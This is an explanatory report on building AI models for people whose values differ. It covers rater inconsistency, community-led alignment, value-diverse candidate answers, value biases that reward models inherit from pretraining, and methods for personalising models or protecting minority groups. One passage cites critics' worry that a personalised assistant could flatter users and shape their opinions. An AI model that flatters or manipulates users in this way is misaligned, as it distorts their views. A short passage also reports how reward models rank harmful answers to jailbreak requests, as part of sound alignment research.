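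They also compared ratings of requests that meant the same thing in different words, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

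Having many people rate each answer cancels out errors only if the errors are equally likely to go in either direction, but inconsistent raters tended to be more lenient. Averaging everybody's ratings would therefore produce a more permissive system than using only the consistent raters. The consistent raters aren't necessarily right, though. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, which may account for part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

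Another reply is that most disagreement between raters has a real basis. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and plain mistakes accounted for fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. This is good evidence against treating every disagreement as an error. But a preference made up on the spot isn't a mistake in this sense, so the analysis doesn't show how many of the other disagreements reflect preferences that raters would still hold the next day.

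To find out whether raters disagree because they want different things or because their own preferences are unstable, a builder can show them a small share of the comparisons again a few weeks later. Suppose two raters disagree on 27% of comparisons, as InstructGPT's did. If each rater reverses 25% of their own choices, most of the disagreement could be due to unstable preferences, and a more varied set of raters may add little. If each reverses only 5%, the raters want different things, and it matters a great deal who they are.

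Whether to drop inconsistent raters depends on their role. If they are checking advice on registering a death, the company has good reason to drop them. On a panel that decides policy, dropping them would be like taking the vote away from people who change their minds. It could also change the outcome, as the PluriHarms verdicts show.

### Taking part instead of being sampled

In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that a handful of companies control what language models present as true, harmful or helpful, and that hiring more varied raters does not change this. They say communities should instead help shape the systems they use, in the setting where they will use them, with room for members to disagree.

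Part of their case is about working conditions. Raters often face heavy workloads and strict quality checks, and may have to redo rejected work without pay, so they tend to give the answers they think the client wants. A company that hires a devout rater to represent devout users could end up with the rater's guess at company policy instead of the rater's own views. Conditions vary, however. In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 contractors who responded agreed that their pay was fair, although about half the team did not respond.

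Peter and Devlin also criticise studies like PRISM for consulting people without giving them any power over the finished system. In their most telling example, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model. The public's principles overlapped little with the company's own, yet Anthropic adopted only one of them in its later models.

Peter and Devlin also doubt that people can write good rules without knowing the setting. One earlier study produced the rule that an assistant "should not pretend to know the user personally". This rule is sensible for a chatbot that advises voters, one of the two applications they discuss, but it would spoil the other, a video game character who is supposed to be the player's old friend.

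One reply is that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products respond. Coyne points out that keeping decisions with the developer also makes clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Ouyang and colleagues think it impossible to train one system whose trade-offs everyone would endorse, however many people take part. The people who volunteer for a community project may also be no more typical of the community than paid raters are. Peter and Devlin do not insist on handing over complete control, and they accept that changing how companies train models is no substitute for wider social change.

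The biggest practical difficulty is knowing which community to invite. The makers of a general-purpose assistant can't know this before release, and afterwards they may find thousands of communities that want different things. The funeral company has a much easier choice because it knows which towns its funeral homes serve. It could invite bereaved families, local clergy and its own staff to decide whether the assistant should mention cheaper funerals. There are other reasons to ask them, even if their decision doesn't predict what the next customer wants.

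The company would also have to decide in advance whether the panel's decisions are binding. Coyne warns against presenting raters as independent while the designers keep control, because this seems to shift responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide. If the managers intend to overrule the panel whenever cheaper funerals hurt sales, they should call the panel advisory.

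## Showing raters answers that differ in values

Suppose the funeral company has hired devout and secular raters in the right proportions. It shows them the message "I'm struggling with a loss" and four candidate answers from its assistant:

1. "I'm so sorry. Remember that healing takes time."
2. "I'm sorry for your loss. Be gentle with yourself this week."
3. "That sounds very hard. Would you like to tell me about them?"
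4. "I'm sorry. A friend or a counsellor may be able to help."

The devout raters would all have liked a reply that mentions God's comfort. Since there isn't one, they pick answer 3, which at least gives them a chance to bring up their faith. The secular raters pick it too, because it is the warmest. The company learns that people like to be asked about the person who died, which is useful, but it learns nothing about religion.

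The reward model can't fill this gap, because none of these pairs of answers includes a religious one. It will still score a religious answer if one appears later, but that score will come from other comparisons or from the language model that the company turned into a reward model.

Builders usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same request, with some randomness in its word choice. If the model writes a religious reply 4% of the time, the chance that four independent answers include at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Raising the chance to 60% would take 23 answers, too many for a rater to compare carefully.

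### What people choose and what models write

The survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Meta published in 2025 and revised in February 2026, was part of Community Alignment, a larger study of this problem. The researchers used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of what people believe and want.

| Dimension | One end | The other end |
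|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular-rational | Religion, family ties, respect for authority, national pride | Reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change |
| Survival or self-expression | Economic and physical security, with little trust in outsiders | Tolerance, equality, care for the environment, a say in decisions |

The researchers first ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of the five countries. Participants could write their own answer if none of those offered suited them. These two dimensions distinguished people's preferences best of the four the researchers considered.

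The main survey used 60 everyday requests, such as asking for productivity tips or a wedding toast. Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote answers reflecting different values, and the researchers hand-picked three for each request, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced. They added Llama's ordinary answer as a fourth option. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people per country, and each person chose a favourite answer to each of 20 requests.

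A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one.

In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the people they were compared with scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

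The other 59% don't necessarily dislike what models write. Americans picked Llama's ordinary answer 61% of the time, and even in India, where it was least popular, people picked it 35% of the time. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the ordinary answer usually gave one side a second option. Without them, the average American made only about five choices across both dimensions, so some of the spread in people's scores must be chance, and the 41% is a rough figure.

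The two dimensions also did not explain differences between countries, although they do in the World Values Survey. People's survey answers about God or national pride may not predict what they want when they ask a chatbot for a wedding toast.

For a builder, the more important result is that a set of four answers often contains no real choice of values. Zhang and colleagues report that in 60% to 80% of cases, four independent answers included none from the traditional or survival side. Averaged across models, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer. Having the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help.

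### Asking one model for different answers

The models could write traditional answers but rarely did so by default, so the researchers asked a model to write all four answers at once, using the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

For example, GPT-4o's four independent answers to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one answer suggested spending just five minutes on the task, while another said life isn't all about productivity.

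Average coverage of traditional answers rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival answers from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. But 40% of sets still had no traditional answer, so a builder who knows that religion matters to its users should explicitly ask for a religious answer.

The answers also need to be equally well written. One of Llama's answers began "As someone who values productivity", and a rater might reject that answer for sounding odd, whatever they think of productivity. When the researchers later built their dataset, they told the model to avoid such openings.

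Contrasting answers can also come from what people have already written. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models match the preferences of online communities, uses Reddit comments that are relevant to a request but differ from one another. The funeral company could use real condolence messages in a similar way, if the families agreed.

### What it does for training

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied answers help a model learn a preference. They took opening messages from PRISM and made three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from one model asked to reflect diverse values. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and always chose the answer closest to a given type of value, such as traditional values.

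They then tried four ways of steering a Llama model towards that value. GPT-4o compared the steered model's answers with the original model's, and the table gives the share of comparisons the steered model won, so 50% means steering made no difference. These results are for traditional values and the smaller of two Llama models.

| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, diverse |
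|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: show the model ten preferred answers | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning: train it on the preferred answers | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| DPO: also train it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GRPO: reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring new answers | 51% | 58% | 83% |

Across both models and all four values, the three training-based methods reached 50% to 65% with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and 55% to 96% with the diverse answers. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. Prompting was less reliable. When the researchers used it to steer the smaller model towards survival values, it reached 43% with the diverse answers and 49% with the originals.

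GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 86% of the time for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. These errors barely weaken the negative result, since the methods failed to learn even GPT-4o's own consistent preferences from independent answers. The positive result is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tested only two broad dimensions. None of the four methods trained a separate reward model on the choices, a step InstructGPT's makers took, and no one tested the steered models on users of a released product.

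### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers also used this method to collect choices from real people. Their public dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, a rater chose one of four answers. In the first turn of a conversation, three answers were generated with the diverse-values instruction and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. In later turns, all four were generated with the instruction.

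Some features of the dataset are useful for studying disagreement. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so a builder can see how people disagree about the same choice. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which shows more of what each person likes.

The funeral company would find some gaps in this data. The researchers told the model that generated the preset requests to avoid mental and physical health, among other topics, so messages about grief probably come mostly from raters who chose to write them. People over 55 struggled so much with the rating software that they needed help by video call, and they make up only 12% of the American raters and 4% of the Indian ones. Every rater had to know some English. The researchers offer a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches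 each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education.

The dataset also records only each rater's favourite answer. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this leaves the order of the other three unknown. If a devout rater picks the religious reply, the company can't tell whether the balanced one would have been an acceptable second choice, which it would need to know to pick a single default for everyone.

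Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of the dataset in *PLURAL*. They trained one small Llama model on the Indian raters' choices and another on the Brazilian raters' choices, then compared each model's answers to everyday dilemmas with a profile of that country's culture from an older survey of managers. The Indian model moved moderately closer to its country's profile, but the Brazilian model did not.

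Agarwal and colleagues propose starting from surveys instead. They had language models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 invented requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Indian evaluators judged the resulting model more typical of their country's values than the one trained on Community Alignment an estimated 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which could be due to chance.

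Surveys cover far more countries than paid raters do, and their samples are representative. But the evaluators judged what is typical of their country, not what they would want for themselves. Community Alignment was also designed to capture differences between people within a country, and a test against national averages can't show whether it does. Turning survey answers into preferences assumes that people want a chatbot to share the values they report, and the comparison between countries in Meta's survey gives some reason to doubt this.

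### Values that are there before rating begins

When the raters' choices don't settle a question of values, the reward model still produces a score. To examine such scores, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven public reward models multiple-choice questions about people's opinions, converted the scores into percentages for each option, and compared these with real respondents' answers. A perfect match would be 1.

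For all PRISM participants together, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the reward model. The choice of model mattered more than the demographic group Elle compared it with. A builder who picks a reward model for its general accuracy may therefore unknowingly be making a large choice about opinions. Telling the models which group to answer for made almost no difference.

Part of this range may come from how Elle converted the scores into percentages. If one reward model gives two options scores of 2 and 1, the percentages are 73 and 27. If another gives them 4 and 2, the percentages are 88 and 12. Both models score the same option higher, but the first will look closer to a public that is split 70 to 30. The conversion has less effect on how groups rank by their match with a model. On a set of American opinion surveys, these rankings were largely similar across the seven models,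 with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education.

The seven models differed in both their training data and their underlying language models, so Elle's study can't show where the differences came from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For that question, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama by the same developer with the same preference data favoured "Freedom".

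The same difference appeared across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found it in the original pretrained models too, before any rater was involved.

They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. More comparisons narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two close. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained after 100,000 comparisons. These experiments used small models and one-word answers, so they can't show how much such a bias would affect a full reply to a mourner.

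Ordinary preference data may do little to change a model's values because it contains so little contrast in values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration through each stage of training. The first stage, training on example answers, had the largest effect. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral, and those trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, became more supportive of immigration, although both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions. Further training on two standard preference datasets changed the models' positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in style.

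Bhatia and colleagues also built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO shifted the models' positions considerably, but less when the preferred side went against what the model had already learned. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, hardly shifted them, probably because its penalty keeps the model close to where it started. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the positions shifted more. Contrasting answers are therefore necessary for teaching a model new values, but the training method can still keep their effect small.

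The funeral company can check whether its ratings determine if a reward model favors religious or secular replies. It could train two reward models on the same ratings, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, and have both score pairs of equally well-written replies, one religious and one secular. Where the two models consistently disagree, their scores probably reflect the base models more than the raters, and the company should collect more ratings of such pairs. If the models agree, they may still share a bias, so the company should also compare their scores with the choices of families who supplied none of the training data.

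## Handling disagreement and leaving choices to the user

Suppose the funeral company has shown its raters two equally well-written replies to "I'm struggling with a loss", one secular and one religious, and 60% chose the secular one. Those 60% hardly mind which reply they get, and the secular one helps them more by only 1 unit on some scale. The other 40% care a great deal, and the religious one helps them more by 10 units. On average, the religious reply is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. But a reward model trained on these choices scores the secular reply higher, by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, because the choices show which reply each rater preferred but not how strongly.

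*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

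### What a single reward model adds up

In both cases the data leaves out something that affected the judgements, either the raters' faith or their income. This missing information is hidden context, which also includes a rater's mood or which of two sets of instructions the rater was following.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen judgement favours it over another answer, averaged over all the other answers:

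$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judgements that favour $a$ over $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

The answer that most people prefer has the higher Borda count when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the company adds a clumsily worded religious reply, which the 60% rank last and the 40% rank between the other two.

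| Reply | Against secular | Against religious | Against clumsy | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Religious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy religious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The well-written religious reply now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% still prefer the secular one. So the outcome can depend on which other candidate answers the builder happened to include.

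Which reply wins can also depend on whether raters are honest. If the 60% pretended to prefer the clumsy reply to the well-written one, the well-written reply's count would fall to 40% and the secular reply would win. Contractors have little reason to do this, but people who must live with the result might.

Averaging over hidden context does not always cause problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that if the hidden context acts like random noise of the same size for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit. Problems arise when the context matters more for some answers than for others, as religion does here.

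No algorithm can solve this in general using comparisons alone. If the 40% preferred the religious reply by only 0.1 units, the secular reply would be better by 0.56 units on average, but every rater would make the same choices as before. A builder could ask raters how strongly they feel, as PRISM's sliding scale did, but people use such scales differently. Giving more weight to strong feelings can also be dangerous, because it favours whoever has the most extreme preferences.

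### Predicting a spread of scores

One response is to have the reward model estimate how much people disagree. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each answer gets a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each answer, and estimates the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

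where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 split means that the fraction in brackets is about 0.25. That could be a small difference in means with little spread or a large difference with a lot of spread, so the model has to learn which it is from how each answer does against others.

The researchers tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They mixed the halves without giving the model the criterion used for each comparison, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness half alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness half alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. A builder who saw such a low figure would know that something important was missing from the data, but not what it was.

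The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these requests. A version of the new method did so for 32% when it ranked answers by their mean score, but for only 13% when it ranked them by the score at the bottom 1% of each answer's range. With the second ranking, the model was no worse at recognising helpful answers to harmless requests.

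Ranking answers by the worst likely reaction makes sense for dangerous answers. For the mourner, it would probably rule out the religious reply because some people would dislike it, even if others want it most. In that case, the range of reactions is more useful as a sign that the assistant should find out who it is talking to.

### Protecting the worst-off group

If the assistant has to give everyone the same reply, the builder can choose one that serves no group badly. For example, the company could replace the clumsy reply with one that mentions both faith and friends as sources of comfort.

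| Reply | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Religious | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 4 | 2.1 |

Ordinary preference learning picks the secular reply, which has the highest Borda count. Maximising the average benefit picks the religious one. Maximising the benefit to whichever group does worst picks the balanced one, because it gives that group a benefit of 0.8, while each of the other replies gives one group 0.

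*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on that last rule. The builder sets the number of groups and starts with a reward model for each, but doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The method assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Reinforcement learning then repeatedly trains the assistant for whichever group it currently serves worst.

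To show the need for this, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two groups with opposing preferences, both played by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing. An assistant trained with that model beat the original assistant 55% of the time when judged by the larger group's preferences and 45% when judged by the smaller group's. The new method raised these figures to 57.5% and 60%, so helping the smaller group did not hurt the larger one. However, the test used only 50 requests, and real groups have less clear-cut preferences than two characters played by a language model.

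The rule also requires comparing benefits between groups. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would not change its predictions, but it could change which group appears worst off. The builder therefore has to put the groups on a common scale, which preference comparisons don't provide. The rule also ignores group size, so a tiny group with unusual tastes could decide what everyone gets.

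### Mixing a few reward functions for each user

The methods so far choose one answer for everybody. Low-rank reward modelling instead gives each person their own reward function, built from a few shared ones:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iK}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

Each $\phi$ is a base function that scores an answer in one respect, and the weights $w_i$ measure how much person $i$ cares about each. In *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The builder first learns the base functions and the raters' weights together, which requires a record of who made each comparison. For a new user, the builder keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the weights.

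Suppose one base function scores how well a reply speaks to faith and another scores how much practical help it gives. A new user puts weight $w$ on faith and $1 - w$ on practical help. The user then compares three pairs of replies, each with a more religious reply and a more practical one.

| Pair | Religious reply's lead on faith | Practical reply's lead on help | Religious reply scores higher if | User chooses |
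|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | $w$ > 0.50 | Religious |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | $w$ > 0.75 | Practical |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | $w$ > 0.60 | Religious |

If the user always chooses the reply with the higher score, $w$ must lie between 0.60 and 0.75. Real choices are less reliable, so the software uses the same loss as an ordinary reward model to calculate the weight that makes all three choices most probable, which is about 0.72 here. For a new pair in which the religious reply leads by 3 on faith and trails by 5 on help, the difference in scores is 0.72 × 3 − 0.28 × 5 = 0.76, so the predicted probability that this user will choose the religious reply is 68%.

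Bose and colleagues tried this on PRISM. They learned base functions from 643 participants and predicted the choices of another 643, using about four comparisons from each new person. The predictions were right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for one shared reward model. On a dataset of people choosing between summaries of Reddit posts, the advantage was 2 to 6 points, even with 50 comparisons from each new person. The advantage may be smaller there because people disagree less about summaries than about the controversial subjects in PRISM.

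Other estimates of how many comparisons a new user must make are higher. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) puts the number at a few dozen. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues kept it to 10 to 20 by always presenting the pair for which the user's preference was most uncertain. With randomly chosen pairs, they needed more than 40 comparisons to do as well as with 15 selected this way.

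Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the result on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons and then chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answers and versions adapted to their preferences. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The base functions came from artificial data about traits such as length and formality, so this is evidence about style more than about values. The researchers used artificial data because their method needs many people to judge the same answers, and few datasets offer that, though Community Alignment now does.

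A new user's mix can differ from every rater's, but it has to use the same base functions. If no rater cared about religion, or the candidate answers never differed on it, no base function will represent faith, and more comparisons from the user won't add one. This is a milder form of the overlap problem, because the raters need to include people who care about faith but don't need to include them in the right proportion.

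Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes having a "jury" of individual reward functions vote on an assistant's candidate answers. As values change, the builder recruits new people, estimates their weights on the base functions from a small number of comparisons, and adds their reward functions to the jury without retraining the base functions. A jury drawn from several past years will lag behind the population. If values move by at most $\delta$ a year and the jury covers the last five years, the lag adds at most $2\delta$ to the error.

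Freedman favours instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Near-duplicates don't affect the result, so the clumsy religious reply could not have changed the winner as it did under the Borda count. In a demonstration with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the estimated reward functions ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of answers correctly. When a jury mixed all three centuries, the choice of voting rule changed the winner on two questions out of three. Freedman chose the base functions by hand, using six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, so the demonstration doesn't test whether a builder could learn functions that would still be adequate decades later.

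### Asking the user

An assistant could skip the comparisons and ask users directly. In GATE, an early method from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their decisions about new cases. Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: choosing articles to read, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for people to judge.

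Asking people yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than having them write a paragraph about their preferences, although for the stealing task the difference could have been due to chance. People found answering the questions no more tiring than writing the paragraph. The paragraphs did worse partly because people don't always know their own rules. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

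Five minutes of questions is reasonable for someone setting up a news feed, but it would be terrible for a widow writing to the funeral assistant at three in the morning. The assistant could ask her one question, such as whether she would like something from her own tradition, and only when the answer would greatly change the reply.

Newer systems often try to avoid asking users questions by inferring their traits from past conversations. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested each step of this process with real conversations, mostly with recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had people judge the results.

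The first step was to extract lasting facts about the user. Judges doubted or rejected many more of the facts drawn from real conversations than of those drawn from the artificial conversations used in most earlier tests. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. Next, people selected about 20% of the facts as relevant to a new request, while the models selected 40% to 60%. Finally, the models wrote answers using only the facts that people had selected. The human judges still considered 54.6% of these personalised answers no better than generic ones, though language models acting as judges rated them more highly.

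"No better" includes answers that were equally good, and the judges were three hired annotators guessing what someone else would want, so the users themselves might have been more pleased or more annoyed. But the errors in the first two steps are a real danger for the funeral company, whose assistant might infer that a user is devout because she once asked it to translate a prayer for a neighbour. Some of these errors are easy to reduce. In a small trial, Zhang, Liu and August used a small model trained on human judgements to flag doubtful facts for revision, and the share of facts that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

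Predicting which answer an individual will prefer also remains hard. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on individual preferences, the best model scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area.

### Writing principles in advance

Instead of collecting more judgements, a company can write down how the assistant should behave and train it to follow the document. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let the public write such a document in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, which Peter and Devlin criticised for its small effect on later models. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's. The organisers kept those with broad support, and Anthropic trained a model to judge and revise answers using those principles.

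OpenAI's 2025 survey started instead from an existing document, the Model Spec, and the company decided which disagreements would change it. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

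Principles have an advantage over stored preferences because they can be conditional. A principle such as "Draw on the user's faith if they mention it, and otherwise leave room for them to" suits both mourners, and the company doesn't need to know how many users are religious. People can also read a principle, argue about it and change it without hiring raters again.

But someone has to think of the condition. The rule about faith exists because somebody noticed that faith matters to mourners. Public votes don't remove disagreement either. Keeping only the principles with broad support leaves out the contested ones, where a builder most needs guidance. A general instruction to use good judgement covers every situation, but much of the model's idea of good judgement comes from training data whose makers never met the users.

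So written principles solve only part of the problem. They work best when users' situations differ, because most people would agree on the right reply once they knew the facts. When users' values differ, the most useful principle is probably to follow the user's wishes, which helps only once the user has expressed some.

### How far an assistant should adapt

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves an imaginary average user. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong on all three. Such people may not complain, because they have never seen a better-adapted assistant. On this view, personalisation benefits everyone, since users with common tastes lose nothing.

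Critics worry, among other things, that an assistant with such detailed knowledge of its users would flatter them. If it learns that a user enjoys agreement, it may agree more and more, and could end up shaping the user's opinions as well as reflecting them. Gârbacea takes this seriously but replies that a single model for everyone also influences people, by pushing them towards the same norms. One study that Gârbacea cites found that nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions when their writers had used language models extensively. Gârbacea would require personalised assistants to keep showing people other points of view, and notes that many users want this.

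Personalization can also harm people outside the conversation. A son may want a death notice that names the illness his mother kept private, and the assistant shouldn't learn to oblige him just because he likes candour. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", which lets style, tone and level of detail vary freely but keeps factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. The assistant may adapt on value-laden and emotional subjects only if users can see, correct and delete what it has learned about them.

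Limits of this kind make privacy harder to protect. In the example with two base functions, the weight of 0.72 on faith in effect records the user's religion, although the user only chose between replies. Gârbacea accepts that systems can infer political views or health from harmless-looking preferences, and recommends collecting as little data as possible. Collecting less data makes it harder to adapt closely to each person, so the company has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

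The case for adapting answers to the user is strong for style, such as length and formality, because mistakes do little harm and the volunteers preferred adapted answers. The case is weaker for values. Gârbacea's claim that nobody loses holds only if the assistant reads people correctly, and in the experiments with real conversations it often didn't. A mourner the assistant wrongly assumes is devout may be worse off than one who gets the bland default answer. For religion, it is safer for the assistant to ask, or to let the user control a setting, than to guess.

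### What the builder still has to settle before release

Even an assistant that adapts to each user needs a default for a new user's first message. If the funeral company starts everyone with the average of its raters' weights, that default again depends on who the raters were. The company could weight the average to match the families it serves, or choose a default that is easy to correct, such as a short, warm reply that invites the person to say more.

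The company also has to decide what users can choose between, when to interrupt them with a question, and which limits no user can change. A setting for Muslim condolences is useless if the assistant can't write a decent Muslim condolence. These decisions require data from people who know each tradition. A few hundred good examples and judges may be enough, even where a forecast of every user's wishes would not be.

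Some choices can't be left to individual users. Several relatives may read the same death notice, so the funeral company needs one policy on whether to mention cheaper funerals. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote but publish the dissenting opinions. The company could do the same by recording who on its panel disagreed with the policy and why. If families later complained, it would know which objections it had already heard.

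## Testing with simulated users

The funeral company now has an assistant with a default tone, a few settings and some fixed limits, but it still has no users. The company can have another language model play the customer to see how the assistant handles a whole conversation.

The builder gives this simulated user a goal, such as finding out what to do after a father's death in a care home, and perhaps a profile with an age, a faith and a way of writing. The simulated user opens the conversation and answers each reply until it reaches its goal or gives up. The builder can then check whether it reached the goal, and can have the same model rate the assistant as a customer would.

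The method suits a company that has not released anything yet. Simulated conversations cost little to run, no grieving person has to read a bad answer, and the company can repeat the same 500 conversations after every change. But a simulated bereaved son is still a language model's prediction of how a bereaved son would behave, and the people who trained that model had not met the company's customers either.

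### The same tasks with people and with simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how far simulated users' behaviour is from that of real people. It used τ-bench, which tests how well an AI agent handles customers' requests about flights or shop orders. The agent can look up and change the company's records, and an automatic check compares the final records with the correct ones. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

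They summarised the results in the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour. For each feature of behaviour, such as the percentage of messages with a polite phrase, the researchers compared the simulator's figure $M$ with the human figure $H$:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent matched people's ratings of the same conversations. The researchers also compared three groups of participants with one another to estimate the highest realistic score.

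| Score | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking and clarifying | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
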